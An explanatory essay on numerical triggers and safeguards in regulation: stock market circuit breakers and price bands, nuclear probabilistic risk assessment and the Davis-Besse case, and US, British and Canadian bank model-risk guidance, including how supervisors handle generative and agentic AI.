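Even the new triggers were soon out of date. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. By then 350 points was only 4.5% of the index, which had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and set off the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. They also suspected that the halts had added to the selling, because the second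 trigger was so close to the first and investors knew that reaching it would stop trading until the next day. In 1998 the exchanges switched to much higher, percentage-based triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%.

Those thresholds did not trigger a halt in the next emergency, the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32.

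A large investor's automated program had been selling S&P 500 futures without regard to price or time. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 a separate trigger at the CME paused these futures for five seconds. The industry body FIA explains that a pause gives new buyers time to meet the wave of *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Selling pressure eased and the futures steadied. The timing suggests that five seconds can be enough to steady a market when the sellers are computers, though buyers might have returned without the pause.

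Trading in individual shares had no such pause. About one security in seven fell more than 10% below its price at 2:40, and some traded at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, but too late for anyone who had already acted on those prices.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share that moved 10% within five minutes, CNNMoney (2010) reported. The halt could begin only after a bad trade had happened, whereas the price bands that replaced it prevent such trades. The exchanges also lowered the market-wide triggers to the present 7%, 13% and 20%, kept the first two in force until 3:25 p.m., and based them all on the broader S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

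### A thousand pauses in one morning

The price bands worked worst on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening because of fears about China's economy. The pauses affected exchange-traded funds (ETFs) most. An ETF holds a basket of shares but trades like a single share, and its price normally stays close to the basket's value because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

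On the morning of August 24, 2015, traders often couldn't tell what the shares held by exchange-traded funds (ETFs) were worth. Nearly half of those shares did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards meant to prevent a disorderly start, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders held back, ETF prices plunged, and the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses. ETFs accounted for about 85% of the pauses, by one estimate quoted in Markets Media. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the ETF pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell.

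Each pause protected investors in one fund from a bad price, but it could also remove a price that traders needed to value something else. Market participants told the SEC that the market corrected itself within 45 minutes without a market-wide halt, and they listed the price bands among the causes of the trouble. The exchanges then worked to make their halts and reopenings more consistent (Compliance Week, 2016).

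The episode also exposed a flaw in the S&P 500, the index used to trigger market-wide halts. At the time, the index used prices from each share's main exchange, so a share that had not opened there still counted at the previous day's price, and the index understated the fall. Its publisher switched to prices from all exchanges.

### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% trigger had never been reached until the Covid-19 pandemic. It then stopped trading four times in eight trading days:

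| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices fluctuated less from second to second afterwards. The group's evidence that the halts helped is much weaker than its evidence that the system worked as designed. Prices are usually most volatile just after the opening, when three of the halts occurred, so some of the calm would probably have come anyway. The group had no comparable days without halts, and it consisted of the exchanges that run the system, advised by large trading and investment firms.

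On 16 March trading halted one second after the opening, before most shares in the index had held their opening auctions. A task force considered switching off the circuit breaker for the first 15 minutes of the day or setting a higher threshold for that period. Several members at first doubted that such early halts made sense, but came to value a simple rule that everyone already knew. The exchanges did correct a mismatch with the futures market. Before three of the halts, index futures had fallen overnight to their own limit of 5%, so traders could not see whether shares were heading for a 7% fall. The CME raised that limit to 7% in October 2020.

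### The magnet effect

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both triggers went off on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January. On the 7th, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four days. They had repeated the American mistake of 1997 by setting a low first trigger close to a second one that ended the day's trading.

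Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the evening and the index is down 6.5%. If it waits and the index falls another half a percentage point, it cannot sell that day. So it sells immediately, as do others in the same position, and their selling pushes the fall to 7%. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had already shown in theory that halts could enlarge price movements by making people trade earlier than they otherwise would.

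*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a breaker. Investors in the model disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow to hold more of them. While the market is open, they can sell as prices fall and repay their debts. A halt would prevent this, so they cut their holdings as the trigger approaches. The buyers value the shares less, so prices fall further and become more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions.

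In the model, whether a circuit breaker helps or harms investors depends on why they trade. A halt leaves them worse off if they trade mainly to share risks, because it stops useful trades, but it can protect them from their own speculation if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.1% and turned back before reaching the trigger. On the four days with halts, the index fell further after trading reopened but never reached 13%, so the group inferred that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the triggers. This evidence is weak because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving little time to sell early, and the index approached the trigger gradually only on 18 March. WFE Research, part of the World Federation of Exchanges, tested the idea more directly using detailed trading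 records. It found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts rather than rush to sell. But this study covers the same four days and also comes from the exchanges' side.

The two countries' results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on how long investors expect to be shut out. Few people will panic and sell to avoid a 15-minute wait, but many might do so to avoid waiting until the next day. In the United States, a 20% fall in the index closes the market for the day, and the index has not come near that threshold since the exchanges adopted it. The Working Group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect at that level.

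### Why a trigger was acceptable here

A mistaken halt does little damage because it stops trading for only a few minutes, or at most for the rest of the day, and everyone still owns what they owned before when trading resumes. Closing a bank is much harder to undo, so the laws on failing banks give officials more room to depart from the numbers. Some people who want slower delegation to AI argue that AI systems cannot simply be halted in this way.

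The S&P 500 is also an unusually good trigger. Unlike a bank's reported capital ratio, it is calculated from the prices of the latest trades, and anyone can watch it. Distorting it would require moving the prices of many large companies at once. It can still fail for technical reasons, and in 2021 the Working Group warned that it had no completely independent backup. The index's publisher said it would arrange one.

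Publishing the trigger makes the magnet effect possible, since investors can rush to trade before a halt only if they know what will cause it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, proposes halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, which would weaken the effect. However, investors would find such a halt harder to anticipate, and the exchanges have so far preferred the simpler price rule.

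The exchanges arrived at the 7% trigger by trial and error, not from theory, after 12% proved too high, 4.5% too low and 10% too high again. They could learn this way because a badly placed trigger fails visibly within minutes, whereas OFHEO's mortgage model was wrong for years before anyone had to act on it. The exchanges could also change their own rules with the SEC's approval, and they did so within six months of the 1997 halts.

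### Trading through the night

From 6 December 2026, five American exchanges, led by Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, are due to trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week, according to The News International's *Wall Street goes 23/5 from Dec 6* (2026). The new session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., when there are fewer buyers and sellers, so a modest order can move a price a long way.

Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), shares will generally have fixed overnight price bands of 20%. The exchanges calculate them from two prices, the official close and the last trade before 7:45 p.m., to account for evening news. If a share closes at $50 and last trades at $48, it can't trade below $38.40 or above $60 that night. When a share reaches a band, its main exchange decides whether to halt trading, which does not pause automatically. The exchange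 may order a halt if, for instance, orders keep arriving outside the band. A halted share stays closed until the overnight session ends.

For the night session, the exchanges have kept the numerical limit on prices but returned the decision to halt to people. They describe this as a first phase and will use data from it to propose permanent rules. The trading firm Optiver points out in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the coordinated market-wide triggers do not apply outside regular hours, and it wants them extended. Under the current rules, a market that falls 7% at midnight can keep trading until morning, and the halt will come just after 9:30 if prices have not recovered.

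## Nuclear safety: risk estimates that may inform but not settle a ruling

Stock exchanges could adjust their triggers after each bad experience, but nuclear regulators can't learn that way because reactor meltdowns are rare and the damage can last for generations. A plant can run for decades without anyone learning that the estimated chance of a meltdown was ten times too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, uses such estimates widely, but its policy is never to base a decision on them alone.

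### Adding up the ways a core can melt

In this method, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. They often draw an *event tree*, which starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works.

Suppose a cooling pipe at a nuclear plant breaks once in 1,000 years. A main pump replaces the lost water, and a backup pump takes over if the main pump fails. Before the water tank runs dry, operators have to switch the running pump to draw water that has collected on the building floor. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the operators fail to make the switch two times in 1,000.

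| Main pump | Backup pump | Operators | Times per million years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Succeed | 988 | Safe |
| Works | Not needed | Fail | 1.98 | Core damage |
| Fails | Works | Succeed | 9.88 | Safe |
| Fails | Works | Fail | 0.02 | Core damage |
| Fails | Fails | No pump to switch | 0.10 | Core damage |

Pipe breaks therefore damage the core 2.1 times per million years. Analysts repeat the calculation for fires, power failures, earthquakes and other initiating events, and add the results to get the plant's *core damage frequency*. They use a *fault tree* to estimate the chance that a pump fails, working backward from the failure to possible causes, such as a stuck valve or a dead motor. They can thus use common small failures to estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened.

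The 0.10 in the last row assumes that the two pumps fail independently. If one in ten failures of the main pump has a cause that also disables the backup, such as the same faulty repair, the pumps fail together about 11 times as often and the total rises from 2.1 to 3.1. Either way, the operators' switch is the largest source of risk, so better training would help more than a third pump. The ranking of risks can be sound even when the overall level is doubtful, as with the German banks' credit models.

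### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The older, *deterministic* approach to nuclear safety uses a fixed list of accidents that every plant must withstand. Engineers add safety margins and spare equipment so that no single failure disables a safety system. The approach also involves implicit judgements about probability. For example, regulators left a rupture of the reactor vessel off the list because they considered it too improbable.

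In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the first full risk assessment of American reactors. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. The NRC published the assessment in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, and its press release put a nearby resident's chance of a fatal injury from a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. According to the agency's own history, the study's executive summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the uncertain calculations supported.

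After complaints from scientists and from Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed its margins of error were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause. They also criticized the study's staff for evading some valid objections. They still considered event trees and fault trees the best tool available when combined with adequate data.

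The Commission accepted these findings in a January 1979 statement, which Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer (not the physicist), forwarded to a licensing board. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the parts where the data were good enough, and it supported wider use of risk assessment. A staff survey had found only three uses of the study that needed reconsideration, including one about the reliability of backup power.

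Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, this restored the study's reputation because its analysts had identified key weaknesses that contributed to the accident. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of risk assessment alongside the traditional methods.

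The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) made this general policy. The agency would use risk assessment more "in all regulatory matters", as far as methods and data allowed, to complement the deterministic approach. One commenter feared that this would mainly remove rules, and another that it would add a new layer of them. The NRC answered that risk assessment could support either change. It also acknowledged that plant owners' existing assessments, which varied in method and detail, were not yet a complete basis for regulatory decisions.

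Utilities complained that prescriptive rules distracted them from important safety problems, and their allies in Congress pressed the NRC for objective standards. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) traces the agency's risk-informed inspection system of 2000 to this pressure.

### Risk-based and risk-informed

The Commission distinguished *risk-based* from *risk-informed* decisions in a 1999 paper issued by its secretary, Vietti-Cook (*White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation*). A risk-based decision depends solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. In a risk-informed decision, officials weigh those results with other factors, including safety margins and defence in depth. The Commission does not endorse risk-based decisions, though it allows probability calculations to be used to show compliance with certain limits, such as those on radiation doses.

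Its main reason is uncertainty, especially about whether the analysis is complete. Analysts can add up the risks only of accidents they have thought of and know how to model, so the estimate treats the risk of any other accident as zero. *Defence in depth* means having several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single one. For example, a strong containment building can hold back radioactive material even after an accident that was missing from the event trees.

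Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies this policy when a plant's owner asks to change the terms of its licence. The current version, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets out five principles. The change should comply with existing regulations or come with a request for an exemption, preserve defence in depth, leave sufficient safety margins, increase risk only slightly if at all, and allow for monitoring of its effects. For the fourth principle, the guide gives thresholds:

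| Increase in core damage frequency, per million years | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The NRC considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | The NRC considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 100 |
| Above 10 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

The thresholds are ten times lower for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can leave.

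Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to test its pumps less often, which would double each pump's chance of failure to two in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the frequency of core damage from pipe breaks rises by 0.3 per million years, in the lowest band. If one in ten main-pump failures also disables the backup, the increase is 1.3, in the middle band. How much scrutiny the request gets therefore depends on an assumption about shared causes of failure, for which data are scarce.

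The guide calls the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry", because the NRC keeps its discretion. This resembles the guided discretion of the countercyclical capital buffer, except that NRC officials have four other principles to satisfy. The thresholds are firm only when a plant approves its own changes without NRC review, under a procedure the NRC allows. If the estimated risk is above the threshold, the owner must bring the change to the NRC.

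The NRC permits only small increases because its estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. It also restricts trade-offs, so an owner may not make a fairly likely accident more frequent and compensate by reducing the danger from a rare earthquake. The NRC acknowledges in the guide that analysts cannot yet calculate how a plant's management and organization affect its risk.

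### Davis-Besse

In 2001, a company named FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel head that covers the plant's reactor vessel. That year, cracks running around nozzles were found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Such a crack could let the pressure inside the vessel blow a nozzle out, leaving a hole through which cooling water would escape. All six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all the nozzles at Davis-Besse.

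GAO later reconstructed the NRC's decision. In mid-September, NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five principles, then drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December. FirstEnergy planned to run it until refuelling at the end of March. The NRC estimated the chance of a nozzle failure at one in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would lead to core damage at one in 370. Multiplying the two gives 54 cases of core damage per million years. The plant's previous estimate for all accidents was 40 to 66, so the nozzles roughly doubled the estimated risk.

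In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials considered the measures "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

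The plant shut down in February 2002. In March, inspectors found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten almost through the six-inch steel head, CBS News reported. The reactor stayed closed for more than two years.

GAO's consultants concluded that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion. French plants had found acid corrosion in the previous decade. The NRC had recognized the danger in a 1994 memo but thought corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head. The NRC also gave its estimate no margin of error, and the consultants thought a proper one would have been so wide that the estimate had little value. The estimate, 54 per million years, was also more than five times the threshold above which the NRC normally rejects a change.

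The agency had no clear rule for how much weight to give the risk estimate, and it did not record its deliberations. Some officials told GAO that they had relied largely on the estimate, while one had disregarded it. Another had wanted the plant shut because the data were too poor for a good estimate.

The NRC (2004) replied that 54 was an intermediate figure that assumed a full year of operation. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the agency put the increase at about 5 per million, in the guide's middle band. Multiplying 54 by 0.13 gives about 7, not 5, but both are in the same band.

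Seven weeks of operation is less dangerous than a year, as the NRC said, but its method allows almost any risk that lasts a short enough time. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 1,000 per million years could run for three days and add only 8 per million to its yearly average. GAO pointed out that another NRC guideline, for temporarily relaxing operating rules, suggests a limit of 0.5 in a million on the added chance of core damage, a tenth of the NRC's figure for the seven weeks. The NRC answered that this limit applies only to decisions about how long equipment may be out of service.

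Leaving out corrosion was a more serious problem than the choice of units, since it was missing from both figures. The NRC said it had to rely on the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, for accurate information and had understood that the company had tried to remove the acid deposits. At the six similar reactors, leaks had left only small amounts of dry, harmless crystals. The agency also noted that a shutdown in December would have revealed the same corrosion. That is a fair defence against the charge that the delay caused the damage, but it also means the plant ran for seven more weeks at a risk nobody had estimated.

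The traditional engineering judgement was no better than the risk estimate. The NRC wrote down its justification only in December 2002, nine months after the discovery. It said Davis-Besse had satisfied defence in depth because all three barriers against a release of radiation were intact and reliable, although the damaged reactor vessel was part of one of them. Weighing an estimate against other evidence helps only if that evidence can reveal the estimate's mistakes, and here both depended on the same false belief about the condition of the vessel head.

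An inspection would have corrected that belief, but it required a shutdown. According to GAO, the NRC thought it could not order a shutdown without direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant. The NRC denied that it dropped the order because its legal case was weak. Its inspector general concluded that it had largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this too, and GAO found no records to settle the matter.

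GAO recommended specific guidance on when to close a plant. The NRC refused, saying that existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers should decide the unusual ones.

### The licensing reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write new licensing rules that suit any type of reactor. In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The new rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. They are optional, so companies can still apply under the old ones.

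Part 53 gives risk estimates a much larger role than the old rules, under which they mostly supplement prescribed requirements. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, describes them as central under Part 53 to classifying equipment by safety importance and to planning for emergencies and security. Applicants also propose their own risk measures and targets. The new rules depart from the traditional requirement that a reactor stay safe if any single component fails, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*.

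These rules still meet the Commission's definition of risk-informed. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* notes that they require defence in depth, though with flexible safety margins. The NRC must also approve the applicant's analysis. But an applicant's estimate can now justify leaving out protection that the old rules would have required.

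There is a good case for the change. The old requirements were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a reactor that uses gas or molten salt would need many exemptions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC expects Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. ExchangeMonitor's *Weaver wants to lean on risk-informed approach in ‘new NRC’* (2026) reports that Doug Weaver, who joined the Commission in December 2025, wants less "conservatism" in its requirements without compromising safety.

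However, new types of reactor have little operating history, so analysts have the least failure data for the designs that Part 53 was meant to help. The NRC first issued its guide to judging risk assessments for these reactors in March 2022, for a two-year trial. It issued a revised version in August 2026, again for trial use (NRC, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, 2026).

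Outside review is shrinking at the same time. The executive order directed the NRC to reduce its advisory committee of reactor safety experts to the minimum the law allows and to send it only "novel or noteworthy" issues. Many new designs should qualify as novel. Still, the Commission concluded in 1979, after problems with the Reactor Safety Study, that proper peer review was fundamental to sound technical decisions.

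Companies that apply under Part 53 must produce a great deal of analysis, and some technology firms and investors want AI to do much of it. Microsoft has announced a collaboration on AI tools that would shorten energy developers' work while keeping it traceable, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*. Nucleation Capital (2026), an investment firm, cites a September proposal by Sam Rieck and N. Prasad Kadambi to use AI agents for risk-informed licensing work. The firm argues that the method "was always sound" and lacked only a way to do the work fast enough.

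The NRC had two and a half months to consider its estimate for Davis-Besse, and it needed an inspection of the reactor head more than it needed speed. An AI system that connected the French corrosion reports with the signs of leakage in Ohio might have given officials a reason to insist on an inspection, but a faster calculation from the same assumptions would have left out the corrosion again.

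## Supervisors' rules for checking models, 2011 to 2026

Bank supervisors mostly tell banks how to check their own models, because a large bank may run thousands, too many for supervisors to review each one. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, review a plant owner's risk estimate when the owner asks for a change.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with looser guidance that does not cover the newest kinds of AI.

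### What the agencies asked for in 2011

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be partly expert opinion, as long as the output was a number. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default clearly met this definition, while a program that drafts letters to customers did not. However, the agencies told banks in a footnote to control less quantitative methods rigorously too.

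On this account, model risk has two main sources. A model can be wrong because of bad data, a mistaken theory or a programming error, or people can use a sound model for something it was not built for. For example, the Federal Reserve later applied BETR, a tool built for smaller banks, to Silicon Valley Bank.

SR 11-7 had three parts. The first was sound development and use. Developers should state a model's purpose, justify its theory and data, and test it with extreme inputs, and users should know its limits. The second was validation by people who had not built the model and had no stake in the result. They should check the model before its first use and after any material change, and review it at least once a year. The third was governance, which included giving control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. Each bank should also keep a *model inventory*, which lists every model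 with its purpose, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates.

The guiding principle was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These reviewers need the right incentives and enough technical skill and influence. For example, a validator has bad incentives if their bonus depends on trading profits, and no influence if the head of trading can ignore them. The agencies also warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

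### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

In January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, went over its limit for value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a model expects a portfolio to exceed only rarely. Its chief investment office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts, and this portfolio contributed to the breach. The bank raised the limit temporarily and, at the end of the month, switched the office to a new model. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach.

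In the first three months of 2012, traders tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion, according to Senate investigators. It later lost at least $6.2 billion.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), citing the bank's own inquiry, reports that part of the fall in VaR came from an error in a spreadsheet formula. The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum. The error therefore halved the measured volatility wherever it occurred, though the bank could not establish exactly how much it lowered VaR.

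On paper, JPMorgan had most of what SR 11-7 called for, including a separate model review group and reports whenever traders exceeded their limits. But the analyst who built the model worked for the traders, had never built a VaR model before and was under pressure to hurry, according to a summary of the Senate's findings in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The analyst then ran the model, loading trading data by hand every day. The reviewers required only limited backtesting and approved the model before the office had automated it, which the office never did.

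The limits were no more effective. Managers largely ignored breaches or ended them by raising the limit, according to a passage of the Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the Senate report also criticized the OCC, which had co-written SR 11-7, for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades.

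These safeguards failed because each one needed somebody to act against the wishes of people who gained from the lower number. When the office missed its commitment to automate, there was no automatic consequence. The reviewers could have made the approval expire on a fixed date, returning the office to the old model unless it had finished the work. The traders would then have had to ask for an extension to keep using the new model.

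Even a correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. VaR covers short periods, and this portfolio lost money over months because it had become too large to sell quickly. But under the old model, the office's reported risk would have stayed high, so managers would have had to shrink the portfolio or openly accept more risk. Given how they treated other limits, they might well have accepted it.

JPMorgan withdrew the new model in May 2012 and raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* mentions concern that JPMorgan had not told investors enough about the change of model.

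### The replacement of April 2026

The three agencies issued their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps effective challenge, validation and the inventory but relaxes much of the detail:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |
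| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on theories and assumptions | Only "complex" ones, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most rule-based software |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data | Also for an urgent business need |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

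A bank now decides how thoroughly to check a model mainly by its *materiality*, which depends on how much business the model affects and what it is used for. A model that prices a $50 billion mortgage portfolio needs rigorous validation. The bank may only have to list a model that forecasts a branch's cash needs and watch whether the model becomes more important.

Some of the relaxed points cover what went wrong at JPMorgan. The agencies warned in 2011 that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk". JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model today, but a bank that treats its spreadsheets as mere arithmetic may check them less. The traders would also have seen ending a breach as an urgent business need. In such cases, the 2026 guidance advises extra controls, such as limits on the model's use.

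The largest change is that supervisors will no longer criticize a bank merely for not complying with the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. SR 11-7 was also issued as guidance, but GAO concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Banks had treated SR 11-7 as mandatory, but they can treat the new version much more like advice, and an examiner who finds an unvalidated model has to show that it is dangerous. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent, broader limits on supervisory criticism because of risks from AI (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

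### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, computer code or images, and agentic AI carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The rules still cover simpler AI, such as a machine learning model that scores loan applications.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a fuller reason in a 2026 speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that technologies like AI may require a different approach. The 2011 guidance's definition of a model supports her first point, since it covered methods that produce numbers, and much of generative AI's output is text.

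The American Banker article accepts that the old framework did not fit large language models, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI. Examiners have been asking about AI in routine examinations since at least June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The agencies say a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Banks are therefore responsible for the risk, but the agencies have not told them what examiners will consider enough.

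The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request collects evidence and opinions, usually before an agency decides whether to write new guidance or rules. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies have issued it since.

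Other supervisors have started to fill the gap. In September the umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean AI since an executive order in September.

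Under the framework, controls may become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026). The April guidance would probably not cover that agent, because it excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the new framework does not bind banks either, but it gives them a much better idea of what examiners will look for.

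### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors have applied their general rules for models to AI. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a system that writes text. The authority considered its general principles sufficient for AI and did not write separate ones. It also expects banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based algorithms, which the American agencies left out.

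Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

A bank that uses one AI system in New York, London and Toronto may therefore have to list it in its model inventory in London and Toronto but not in New York. Under the British and Canadian approach, somebody must own the system and somebody else must check it. The approach is less help with the harder problem of validating a system whose workings the bank cannot see, and it is too early to tell whether it produces better checks.

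### Checking an AI system bought from outside

The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) lists five properties that set generative AI apart from earlier banking technology. Users can give it almost any input, its workings are opaque, it develops unexpected abilities, it can carry out actions, and banks depend on outside companies for it. The Centre argues that supervisors should therefore focus more on outcomes than on processes. Much of SR 11-7 already concerned outcomes, and those parts apply best to generative AI.

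Under SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, validation meant testing a model against its intended use. A general-purpose AI system has no single use, but a bank can validate each use separately. A system that summarizes loan files, answers customers and writes code would then need three entries in the inventory and three sets of tests. The guidance already expected banks to validate "their own use of vendor products".

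It also sensibly advised banks that can't see a model's code to ask the vendor for test results and known limitations, compare the model's output with that of other models, test how it responds to small changes in the input, and plan for losing access to it. All of this applies to AI, although a small bank may struggle to get much evidence from a large AI company. A bank can't learn from its own checks how many other banks depend on the same system and would make the same mistake at the same time. A supervisor could find out by combining the banks' model inventories, much as Behn and colleagues pooled the German banks' credit models.

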